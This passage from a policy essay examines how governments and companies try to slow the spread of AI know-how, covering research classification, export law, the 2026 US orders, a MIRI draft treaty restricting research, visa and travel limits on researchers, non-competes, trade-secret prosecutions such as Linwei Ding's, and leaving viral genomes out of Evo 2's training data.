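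When the government argued about hydrogen bombs, it could point to the destruction of two cities. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that speculative risks from AI, even human extinction, would be enough. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are better evidence that models can cause harm, but they don't show that publishing a particular training technique would cause immediate, irreparable damage. A technique usually needs months of engineering before it produces anything dangerous.

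The constitutional obstacle is smaller for companies than for universities. Courts have long protected academic freedom, and Mark and Scher think commercial research might get weaker protection. A company that wants to keep its methods secret also has no reason to challenge a secrecy order. For companies like OpenAI, classification would mainly mean tighter security rules and criminal penalties for employees who leak. It would stop university researchers and companies that release open models from publishing, and they are the most likely to sue. US classification would not stop DeepSeek from publishing the same method in China.

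Mark and Scher conclude that any such scheme would need a new act of Congress, because agencies can't claim such broad powers without one. They also worry that the rulemaking procedures agencies must follow are too slow for AI. If officials need a year to decide that a technique is dangerous, and rivals typically get such techniques within months, the decision comes too late.

### Why publishing something takes it out of export law

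U.S. export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled technologies, and sharing one with people in certain countries may require a license. Sharing one with a foreign national inside the United States can also require a license, because the law treats this as an export to the person's home country. A training session, a shared file or a conversation can count as one of these "deemed exports."

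Export law has two large exemptions for open science. The first covers information that is already public. The second covers the results of fundamental research, defined as research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The second exemption goes back to President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 of 1985, which still applies. The directive committed the government to leaving federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to using classification where national security required control. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that the exemption lets American researchers work even with nationals of countries the government distrusts.

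Suppose a Chinese doctoral student helps a university laboratory develop a new way to train AI models. If the laboratory intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions, the student can read every notebook without a license. If the same student joins an AI company that keeps its methods secret, the company would need a license to explain any method on the control list to the student. The list has had no general entry for AI training methods, however, so the company could share most of what it knows without a license.

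Adding such an entry would restrict private conversations but not publication. A company would need a license to explain a listed method to a Chinese employee, yet it could publish the method without one. Export law therefore works best when the owner already wants secrecy, and does little about a company like Meta that publishes for commercial reasons. To control publication, a government would have to use classification or something like it, which raises the First Amendment problem again.

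Washington has left the exemption unchanged and attached more conditions to research funding. Mayer Brown describes new requirements for universities to disclose foreign money and train staff in research security. According to the Association of American Universities, recent defense laws bar Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with listed foreign institutions. Universities can still publish what they like under these rules, but they may lose grants because of whom they work with. Congress did not adopt a proposal that would have required universities to track some researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign entities.

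### The control on model weights that never took effect

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that for the first time put the weights of advanced AI models on the control list. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless their weights were already public. A company would have needed a license to send such a model's weights to many countries.

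In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. An official quoted by The Washington Times (2025) called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The chip industry had fought the rule, which also limited chip sales to most of the world, while Anthropic had asked for stronger controls on chips.

The rule never applied, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. It had the same gap as the rest of export law, in that a developer could escape the control by publishing its weights. It also did not cover the methods that produced those weights.

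### What Washington did in 2026

No public record from 2026 shows the US government trying to classify AI training methods. Its main measures concerned finished models.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing for developing or publishing models. According to an analysis in Just Security, mandatory licensing would have needed a legal basis that the order did not invoke. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as focused on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

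Ten days later the government used export law much more forcefully, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that Anthropic turned the models off for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. Digital Policy Alert records that the government withdrew the order on 30 June.

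Cyber Security News reports that the Commerce Department had never before used this power on a commercially available AI model. The department could probably use a similar order to stop a company from sharing an unpublished training method with foreign staff, since such a method doesn't qualify for either exemption. The company would have to take those people off the project, get licenses for them, or stop using the method, because switching off a product for eighteen days would not solve the problem.

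The review system that grew out of the June order also covers models but not ideas. According to the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, it applies to general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The institute argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because the June directive showed companies what the government could do to them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Whichever models the system covers, a researcher who writes a paper on a cheaper way to train them does not have to submit it for review.

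### Know-how that travels with money

Investors can also spread knowledge. In the Federal Register (2024), the Treasury Department explained that American investments often come with management help and access to networks of talented people. An investor who has helped build several AI companies can tell a Chinese start-up whom to hire and what mistakes to avoid without sharing anything on an export control list.

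In 2023 President Biden signed an order restricting some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. In December 2025 Congress put the program into law and extended it to more technologies and countries. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the new law. The television station KSAT reports that they would restrict investments above $50,000 in AI, supercomputing, biotechnology and hypersonic systems in China, Russia, North Korea and other "countries of concern". Stock purchases and many other financial investments would be exempt. The Treasury will take comments until 13 March 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe, before it issues a final version. The existing rules stay in force until then.

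A rule triggered by investment is easier to enforce than one triggered by sharing ideas, because an investment leaves a record in contracts and bank transfers. In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for failing to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. But the rules cover the investment and not the advice that comes with it. An experienced engineer can give the same advice for free without investing, and a Chinese company can raise money at home. The rules probably matter most for start-ups that need foreign backers for introductions abroad.

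### A treaty that would ban some AI research

Neither American nor Chinese law can stop the other country's laboratories from publishing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing this with a treaty led by both countries. The draft, written at MIRI, would limit the compute used for training and ban some research. It is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely, not to protect one country's lead.

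Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here because, as Barnett argues, limits on compute become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. A single new idea could also undermine the limits without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

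Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to get there
- methods of training models across scattered sites so that monitors miss them, or of evading the treaty's compute limits
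- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled research, which member states would monitor, and prohibited research, which they could not fund, host, teach or publish. The division could move the boundary as the technology changed.

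To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's home government could observe. They would track where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. States would have to protect whistleblowers, offer them and their families asylum, and treat confidentiality agreements as void where they blocked a report. If the treaty's council agreed unanimously, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest banned research.

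This last check may be the most useful, since it looks for a secret idea where someone has to use it. But auditors and interviews let a rival state learn about the research they are checking, a risk Scher and colleagues admit. The risk matters little while the treaty holds, but if the treaty collapses, each side keeps whatever its inspectors learned.

### How good are the precedents?

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act, secrecy orders on patents and deemed-export rules as evidence that governments already restrict dangerous knowledge. All three leave out much of what the treaty would cover. Only the Atomic Energy Act covers ideas that private researchers develop without asking the government for anything, and its constitutionality remains unsettled.

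At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on guidelines limiting their own work on combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out certain dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms, but biologists could carry on with the rest of the field. A comparable AI rule would ban a few kinds of training run and allow general improvements in efficiency, whereas the MIRI draft targets those improvements.

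The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a better model for managing people. It gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they had less reason to sell their skills to other countries. Scher and colleagues cite it as a sign that incentives can complement penalties. Paying AI researchers to change fields would probably cost far more per person, though.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets its members request inspections on short notice. They requested none in the first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have been unwilling to accuse one another.

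### Where the draft runs into trouble

The treaty's definition of restricted research depends on words like "significantly" and "dramatically", but AI often progresses in small steps. Five techniques that each improve efficiency by a quarter together triple it, though none looks dramatic alone. Allowing them would permit about a year of normal progress, while banning them would restrict ordinary engineering, including work to make a medical model cheaper to train, because the same training technique can often improve both medical and general models.

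The Atomic Energy Act's limits are easier to define because few physicists need to know how to build a bomb. The MIRI draft treaty's limits are harder to define, so it lets officials revise them. That flexibility makes sense for a changing technology, but it makes the rule harder to defend in an American court. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing scheme for AI models could survive a court challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to judges. Researchers who can't tell which papers are illegal until officials decide would have a strong argument that the treaty lacks clear standards.

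A treaty doesn't exempt the US government from the First Amendment, so a ban on teaching or publishing would face the Pentagon Papers test. A ban on running certain experiments would have a better chance in court, because training a model on thousands of chips is closer to conduct than to speech. The government might rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to listed terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. But that case concerned help to specific foreign groups, so it offers more support for a ban on training a hostile government's engineers than for a ban on posting a paper for everyone. The legal analysis, which Aaron Scher worked on along with the treaty draft, treats research classification as harder to defend in court than the licensing of models.

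Verification also depends on how many people can make progress in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. Two governments could interview and track a group of that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. According to the draft's own discussion, a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without intelligence agencies noticing.

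Whistleblowers help least against small secret groups. If each member of a secret project independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, a project with a hundred people would almost certainly be exposed, while one with five would have a 77% chance of staying hidden. Real conspirators would also pick colleagues they trusted. AI systems that do research make the problem worse, because a team can get more done with fewer people who might talk. A small group would still need many chips to test whether most new training methods work at scale, and the draft's best chance of catching the group is when it tries to use those chips.

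## Immigration, travel and employment rules for researchers

AI researchers have skills that no file contains, so encryption and secrecy orders can't keep those skills in one place. Governments can restrict the researchers, either by keeping foreigners out of the laboratories where they would learn or by stopping their own experts from leaving. Employers can use contracts and lawsuits to slow moves between companies. Some of these rules can limit the spread of tacit knowledge, which most other policies can't do. But a researcher who can't work in one country or company can usually work in another, which may be the rival that the rule was meant to hold back.

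### Foreign researchers in the United States

Any American attempt to keep foreigners away from AI would affect much of the country's own AI workforce. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, looked at researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

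Most leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions stay in them. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. If the government had expelled all 100 to stop know-how from reaching China, it would have lost the 87 who stayed in order to guard against at most 13 who left. But the sample leaves out students who went home before 2019, so it probably understates how many return.

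A narrower rule, Presidential Proclamation 10043, has since 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. CSET estimated in 2021 that it would stop 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who begin American graduate programs in science and engineering each year. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Within weeks, as part of a trade truce, President Trump said that Chinese students were welcome.

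### The $100,000 visa fee

The most disruptive recent measure was the one-time fee of $100,000 that Trump imposed in September 2025 on new petitions for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000, according to Financial Express' *Relief for H-1B applicants*. The administration presented the fee, which was unrelated to secrecy, as a way to protect American workers from cheaper foreign labor.

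Courts have disagreed about whether the president can impose the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it in December 2025. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by twenty states, because he considered it a tax that the president had no power to impose. On 24 July an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee during the government's appeal, as The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains. A California judge also ruled against the government on 30 September, and the government appealed on 9 October. The dispute may reach the Supreme Court.

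As a backup plan, the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August a fee of $103,265 on every petition that counts toward the annual limit of 85,000 visas, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026). The Labor Department has also stopped processing applications from eight companies, including Microsoft, for a certificate that most employers need before they can sponsor a worker for permanent residence.

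These measures would do little to keep AI know-how from a rival. The original fee applied only to people getting their visas at a consulate abroad, so a Chinese student who finished a doctorate at Stanford and took a job nearby could avoid it by changing status inside the country. Leading researchers can apply for the O-1 visa for "extraordinary ability", which has no annual limit and was exempt from the fee. The $100,000 fee is a small part of what companies pay for the most sought-after people, but a much bigger obstacle for a start-up or a university laboratory hiring a postdoctoral researcher.

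### Where the jobs go when visas run short

Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, studied what companies do when they can't get visas for skilled foreign workers in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* She first used the sudden drop in the annual H-1B limit from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal year 2004, which hurt companies that depended on these visas much more than companies that rarely used them. She then used the lotteries the government held in 2007 and 2008, when applications exceeded the limit and chance determined which companies got fewer visas than they had applied for.

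Both methods showed that multinational companies that lost visas hired more people at their foreign offices, mostly in Canada, India and China. The effect was strongest in research-intensive businesses. On average, a company added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa it failed to get. The most international companies added about 0.9, so they moved nearly all of those jobs abroad.

This is strong evidence about multinationals, because the lottery means the result can't be explained by weaker companies getting fewer visas. It is weaker evidence about AI start-ups, which may have no foreign office to hire through. Glennon's data also cover ordinary skilled workers, few of whom had rare expertise. Still, the leading AI companies are now large and international enough to respond as the multinationals in her study did.

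The effect of this on a rival depends on where the new office is. A researcher in Toronto still works for an American company under its security rules, while one in Beijing can quit and join a Chinese company without leaving the country. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, trained many people who later led AI work at Chinese companies.

Other governments also recruit the people America turns away. When Canada offered work permits to H-1B holders in July 2023, applicants took all 10,000 places within two days. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers in October 2025, a few weeks after Trump announced his H-1B fee. Applicants for the Chinese visa do not need an employer to sponsor them.

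Visa limits can delay a rival that needs people trained in American laboratories, but China needs such people less than it used to. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked at about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Only about a quarter had spent any time at an American institution.

### Qian Xuesen

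The best-known case of a country expelling an expert is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets during and after the Second World War. In June 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it and decided to go back to China.

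Immigration officials then began proceedings to deport him, while other officials kept him from leaving because he knew too much. The government seized his papers, locked him up for two weeks and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date. The United States let him go in 1955, during talks in Geneva where the two governments discussed Americans held in China.

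Qian became the first head of China's missile research institute in 1956. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960 and fired a nuclear-armed missile of its own in 1966. Dan Kimball, a senior US Navy official when Qian lost his clearance, later called the affair the stupidest thing the United States ever did.

The five-year wait made some of Qian's knowledge obsolete, since American rocketry moved quickly in the early 1950s. But he could still choose what to build, train engineers and organize a program from almost nothing, which was what China needed. The United States would have kept more know-how from China by restoring his security clearance.

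It is hard to say how much Qian sped up China's missile program. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and technicians until 1960, and China would certainly have started a program without him. One deported AI researcher would probably matter less to China today than Qian did in 1955, because China already has thousands of capable AI engineers. A researcher who was one of the few people to have overseen the biggest training runs could matter more.

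### China's limits on travel by AI experts

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by its AI talent. In March 2025 its authorities advised AI executives against visiting the United States, partly for fear that American companies would poach them, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times published as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

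China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Extending the practice to private firms was unusual, as was choosing people for their importance to the country instead of their rank. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that in September the authorities widened the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips. Engineers who travel have a strong reason to return if their families stay behind.

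Bloomberg's accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the government has not published a list or commented on it. Outsiders do not know how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

Since 15 September 2026, a separate public regulation has let officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in ways that might endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*. Its wording alarmed ordinary citizens as well as foreign businesses. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes a Beijing resident who began to worry when warnings about the date filled his social media.

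Travel limits have a big advantage over most of the rules in this section because they need not expire. An engineer who can't leave the country can't join an American company next year or in ten years. But the engineer can still send messages and publish papers, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish much of what they discover. The limits therefore mainly protect unpublished work and tacit skill.

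Travel restrictions also affect people who aren't on any list yet. Bloomberg notes that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. A 22-year-old who expects to lose the right to travel at 30 has a reason to leave now. If the Carnegie figures are a guide, most of those who establish themselves in America will not come back.

Researchers already abroad face a similar choice. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* mentions reports that growing numbers are returning to China, including an AI chip researcher who trained at Oxford. But the AI scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, joked that these "might be one way journeys". If the travel limits kept twenty senior engineers at home but persuaded thirty younger ones to settle in California,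 China would lose know-how to the rival it was guarding against. The younger engineers would know less about current projects, so the harm would come later than the benefit.

### Manus

The Manus case shows how far Beijing will go when a whole team leaves. Manus is an AI agent that the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched in March 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company for $2 billion at the end of December.

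Founders and investors had hoped that a move to Singapore, which they called "Singapore-washing", would keep a company clear of both Beijing and Washington. But parts of Manus were still registered in China, and its founders still went there. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of them, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about the sale to Meta and told them not to leave the country (The Straits Times, *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*). On 27 April the agency ordered Meta and Manus to reverse the sale (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*).

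In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). By August, Manus was telling users it would be independent again.

The order returned the company, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned. Meta had owned Manus for more than five months before the separation began, long enough for its engineers to read the code and question the people who wrote it. Five months is a sizable part of the lead that an AI product usually has. Beijing probably gained more from the effect on other founders, who now know that moving to Singapore may not protect a sale to an American company.

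Some of them will instead move earlier, before they have anything Beijing would want to keep. They could also avoid going back. The order against Manus worked partly because its founders were in China when the authorities wanted them to stay.

### Taiwan, South Korea and an American precedent

Under a 2022 amendment, Taiwan also requires people who work on state-designated core technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before visiting mainland China. This requirement can continue for three years after they leave the job. Under a companion law, passing such technologies to hostile foreign powers is punishable by up to twelve years in prison.

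In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the theft of secrets about the most advanced chips made by TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment. A travel rule aimed at China would not have stopped him, because it would not have covered Japan.

South Korea relies more on contracts. A 2022 law lets companies with designated strategic technologies name key experts and sign agreements with them that limit their moves to foreign competitors. Courts also enforce ordinary promises not to join a rival. In March 2024 a Seoul court barred a former researcher at the memory-chip maker SK hynix from working for its American competitor Micron, with a fine of ten million won (about $7,500) for each day of violation. The researcher had left SK hynix in July 2022 with a two-year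 ban, so only about four months of it remained when the court ruled.

Since October 2022, the United States has also required its own citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Several suppliers withdrew their American staff within days. The rule applies wherever the person lives, and it blocks hands-on help, which is the main way to pass on tacit skill. It worked quickly because only a few companies are involved and they sell equipment under contract. It doesn't cover an American who joins a Chinese AI laboratory to design training methods.

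These rules mostly concern chips. To extend them to AI, a government would have to decide who counts as an expert in a field where the important knowledge changes every few months and people can work from any country with an internet connection.

### Three ways for an employer to slow a departure

Employers also have three main ways to delay a departing researcher, which differ in what they forbid and who pays.

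| | Non-compete clause | Paid notice | Trade-secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Working for a competitor after leaving | Working for anyone else while still on the payroll | Taking, using or revealing particular secrets |
| Usual length | Six months to two years | A few weeks to a year | As long as the information stays secret |
| Who bears the expense | The worker, unless the law requires compensation | The employer, who pays a salary for no work | The employer, who has to sue and prove the case |
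| Does it hold back general skill? | Yes, until it ends | Yes, until it ends | No |

In Britain, paid notice that the employee spends away from work is called "garden leave". Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

Trade-secret law is narrower. American federal law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't generally know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Courts have long held that a worker's general knowledge and skill belong to the worker, because otherwise an experienced engineer could hardly change jobs. A company that sues must also identify the secret, which it can do for a file of training settings but not for an engineer's tacit skill. Rivals may also legally discover the secret themselves or work it out from a product they bought.

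Some American states let a judge keep someone out of a new job because that person would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California, where most leading AI companies are, does not allow this. Under federal trade-secret law, judges also cannot block a job merely because of what the person knows. They need evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret.

### What happened when Michigan allowed non-competes

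Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming studied the effect of non-competes in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). Michigan had refused to enforce them since 1905. In 1985 the legislature repealed that ban, apparently by accident, while reforming the state's antitrust law, and existing non-competes suddenly became enforceable. No one had lobbied for the change, so it is unlikely that some trend in Michigan caused both the new law and its effects.

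The researchers used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared Michigan with states that continued to ban non-competes, and controlled for upheavals in the car industry. After Michigan's ban ended, its inventors' job mobility fell by 8.1% relative to the other states. The drop was roughly twice as large for inventors whose skills were most useful to their current employer and for those who specialized in a narrow field.

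An 8% fall slows the spread of ideas very little. In the simple model of lead time, the mean lead is four months when all three routes have a rate of one a year. If departing employees cause all the leaks and non-competes prevent 8% of them, the mean lead grows by about three days. If non-competes prevent 16%, as they might for specialists, it grows by a week.

This calculation may understate the effect of non-competes. The study counts all moves between employers, but the contracts forbid only moves to competitors, so the effect on those moves could be much larger. Patent records also miss people who change jobs and then stop patenting. Michigan's inventors in the 1980s were less valuable to competitors than AI researchers are now, so fewer employers would have gone to court to keep them.

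Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh later studied where Michigan's inventors went. The rule led more of them to move to states that did not enforce non-competes, and the effect was strongest among the most productive. A country that introduced strict non-competes for AI researchers would risk losing some of its best ones to a rival country that didn't.

### California's ban and the failed federal rule

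California has refused to enforce almost all non-competes since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers in California spread knowledge whenever they changed jobs. The same ban now makes it hard for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to stop a departing researcher from immediately joining a competitor, which may partly explain why these companies stay so close together.

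In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck it down in August 2024, two weeks before it was due to take effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. States therefore still set their own rules, which are diverging. Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold some highly paid workers to non-competes of up to four years.

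A federal law could override California's ban on noncompete agreements for AI researchers. It would delay moves between American companies, most of which send know-how to a company subject to the same export controls and security demands. That might help a government that wants few companies to have a capability. But it could make it harder to stay ahead of China, because it would slow the exchange of ideas at home without affecting foreign rivals that steal, infer or rediscover them.

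### Notice periods at Google DeepMind

English courts enforce non-competes that are no wider than necessary to protect a company's interests. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was using them to keep staff from joining rivals. Some researchers on its Gemini models had six-month non-competes, and some senior staff had to wait a year, on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair, asking how to get out of their contracts.

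How much such a wait protects depends on how quickly rivals would learn the same things without the researcher. Suppose a researcher leaves with ten secrets, and a rival has a constant chance of inferring or rediscovering each one, taking six months on average. The rival would still lack between three and four of them after six months, and only one or two after a year. If each secret took a year on average, the rival would still lack about six after six months and nearly four after a year. A year is therefore long enough for specific secrets to lose much of their value, though the researcher's general skill would lose almost none.

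During the wait, DeepMind pays a year's salary for no work, and the field loses a year of the researcher's output. Researchers who know about the clause can refuse to sign it or take a job in California instead, which moves talent from London to places where the rule doesn't apply. The policy would work better if every country competing for these researchers had it, but California, where many of the competing offers come from, has shown no sign of changing its law.

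### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The law deals with departing employees best when they steal files, but the case of Linwei Ding shows that the process is slow even then. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied confidential files into his personal cloud account. The files described Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into a machine that can train large models.

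While he was copying the files, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan wrote in one document that its team had "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and only needed to copy and upgrade it. When he traveled to China to promote the company, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

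Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Prosecutors said he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could read the documents and that nobody had shown he made money from them.

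In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first American conviction for economic espionage related to AI. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Ding applied to a government talent program, but only in late 2023.

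The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but the federal sentencing guidelines recommended between zero and six months. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months because Chhabria thought the guidelines did not reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

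In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). That was more than three years after the last upload, far too late to take the files back if they had been useful to anyone in China.

A prosecution can therefore delay a rival only by discouraging the next thief. A sentence of under a year is probably a weak deterrent for someone who hopes to found a billion-dollar company, although Ding also lost his career in the United States. The sanctions may matter more to Chinese companies considering hiring someone like him. But if Ding had left the files behind, trade-secret law would have let him take what he had learned in four years of building Google's systems to any employer, and only export rules might have limited what he could tell a Chinese one.

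### xAI's lawsuits over departing staff

Companies have found it hard to use trade-secret law against competitors that hire their employees, but they can sometimes use it to restrict the employees themselves. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of copying confidential files. A judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor. Li denies wrongdoing. The order shows that even in California a company can get something like a short non-compete if it has evidence of copied files.

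In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. It claimed that eight former employees had taken source code and other secrets to OpenAI, and that OpenAI had recruited them for that purpose. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the complaint did not describe any misconduct by OpenAI itself. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged theft or that the employees used stolen secrets after they arrived.

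xAI tried again with a revised complaint that concentrated on Li's recruitment, including a presentation he gave to OpenAI. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too and did not allow another attempt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She held that asking a candidate about earlier work does not amount to encouraging the candidate to reveal secrets, as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* explains. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

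If the ruling stands, a company that loses staff will need evidence of what happened inside its competitor, and it can rarely get that evidence before it sues. An interviewer can learn from a candidate which experiments failed without either of them copying a file, and the former employer will probably never find out.

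## Controls on access to data

An engineer who changes jobs can remember an idea, but nobody can memorize a large dataset. A rival has to copy the files or collect the data again, so a control on data has something specific to restrict. How well the control works depends largely on how many people already have a copy. For example, a few laboratories may hold measurements of how mutations change a virus, while anyone can download the text of a public website.

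### Leaving dangerous biology out of training

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. One, Evo 2, learned from 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Models of this kind can already design working viruses. ScienceBlog reports that sixteen AI-designed viruses, about 5.6% of the designs, reproduced and attacked their target bacteria without harming unrelated strains.

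Evo 2's developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data to make it harder to design viruses that attack people. On some tasks involving those viruses, the model did no better than chance. But anyone can download the model's weights and continue its training (fine-tuning), so leaving the data out protects people only if users can't cheaply put it back.

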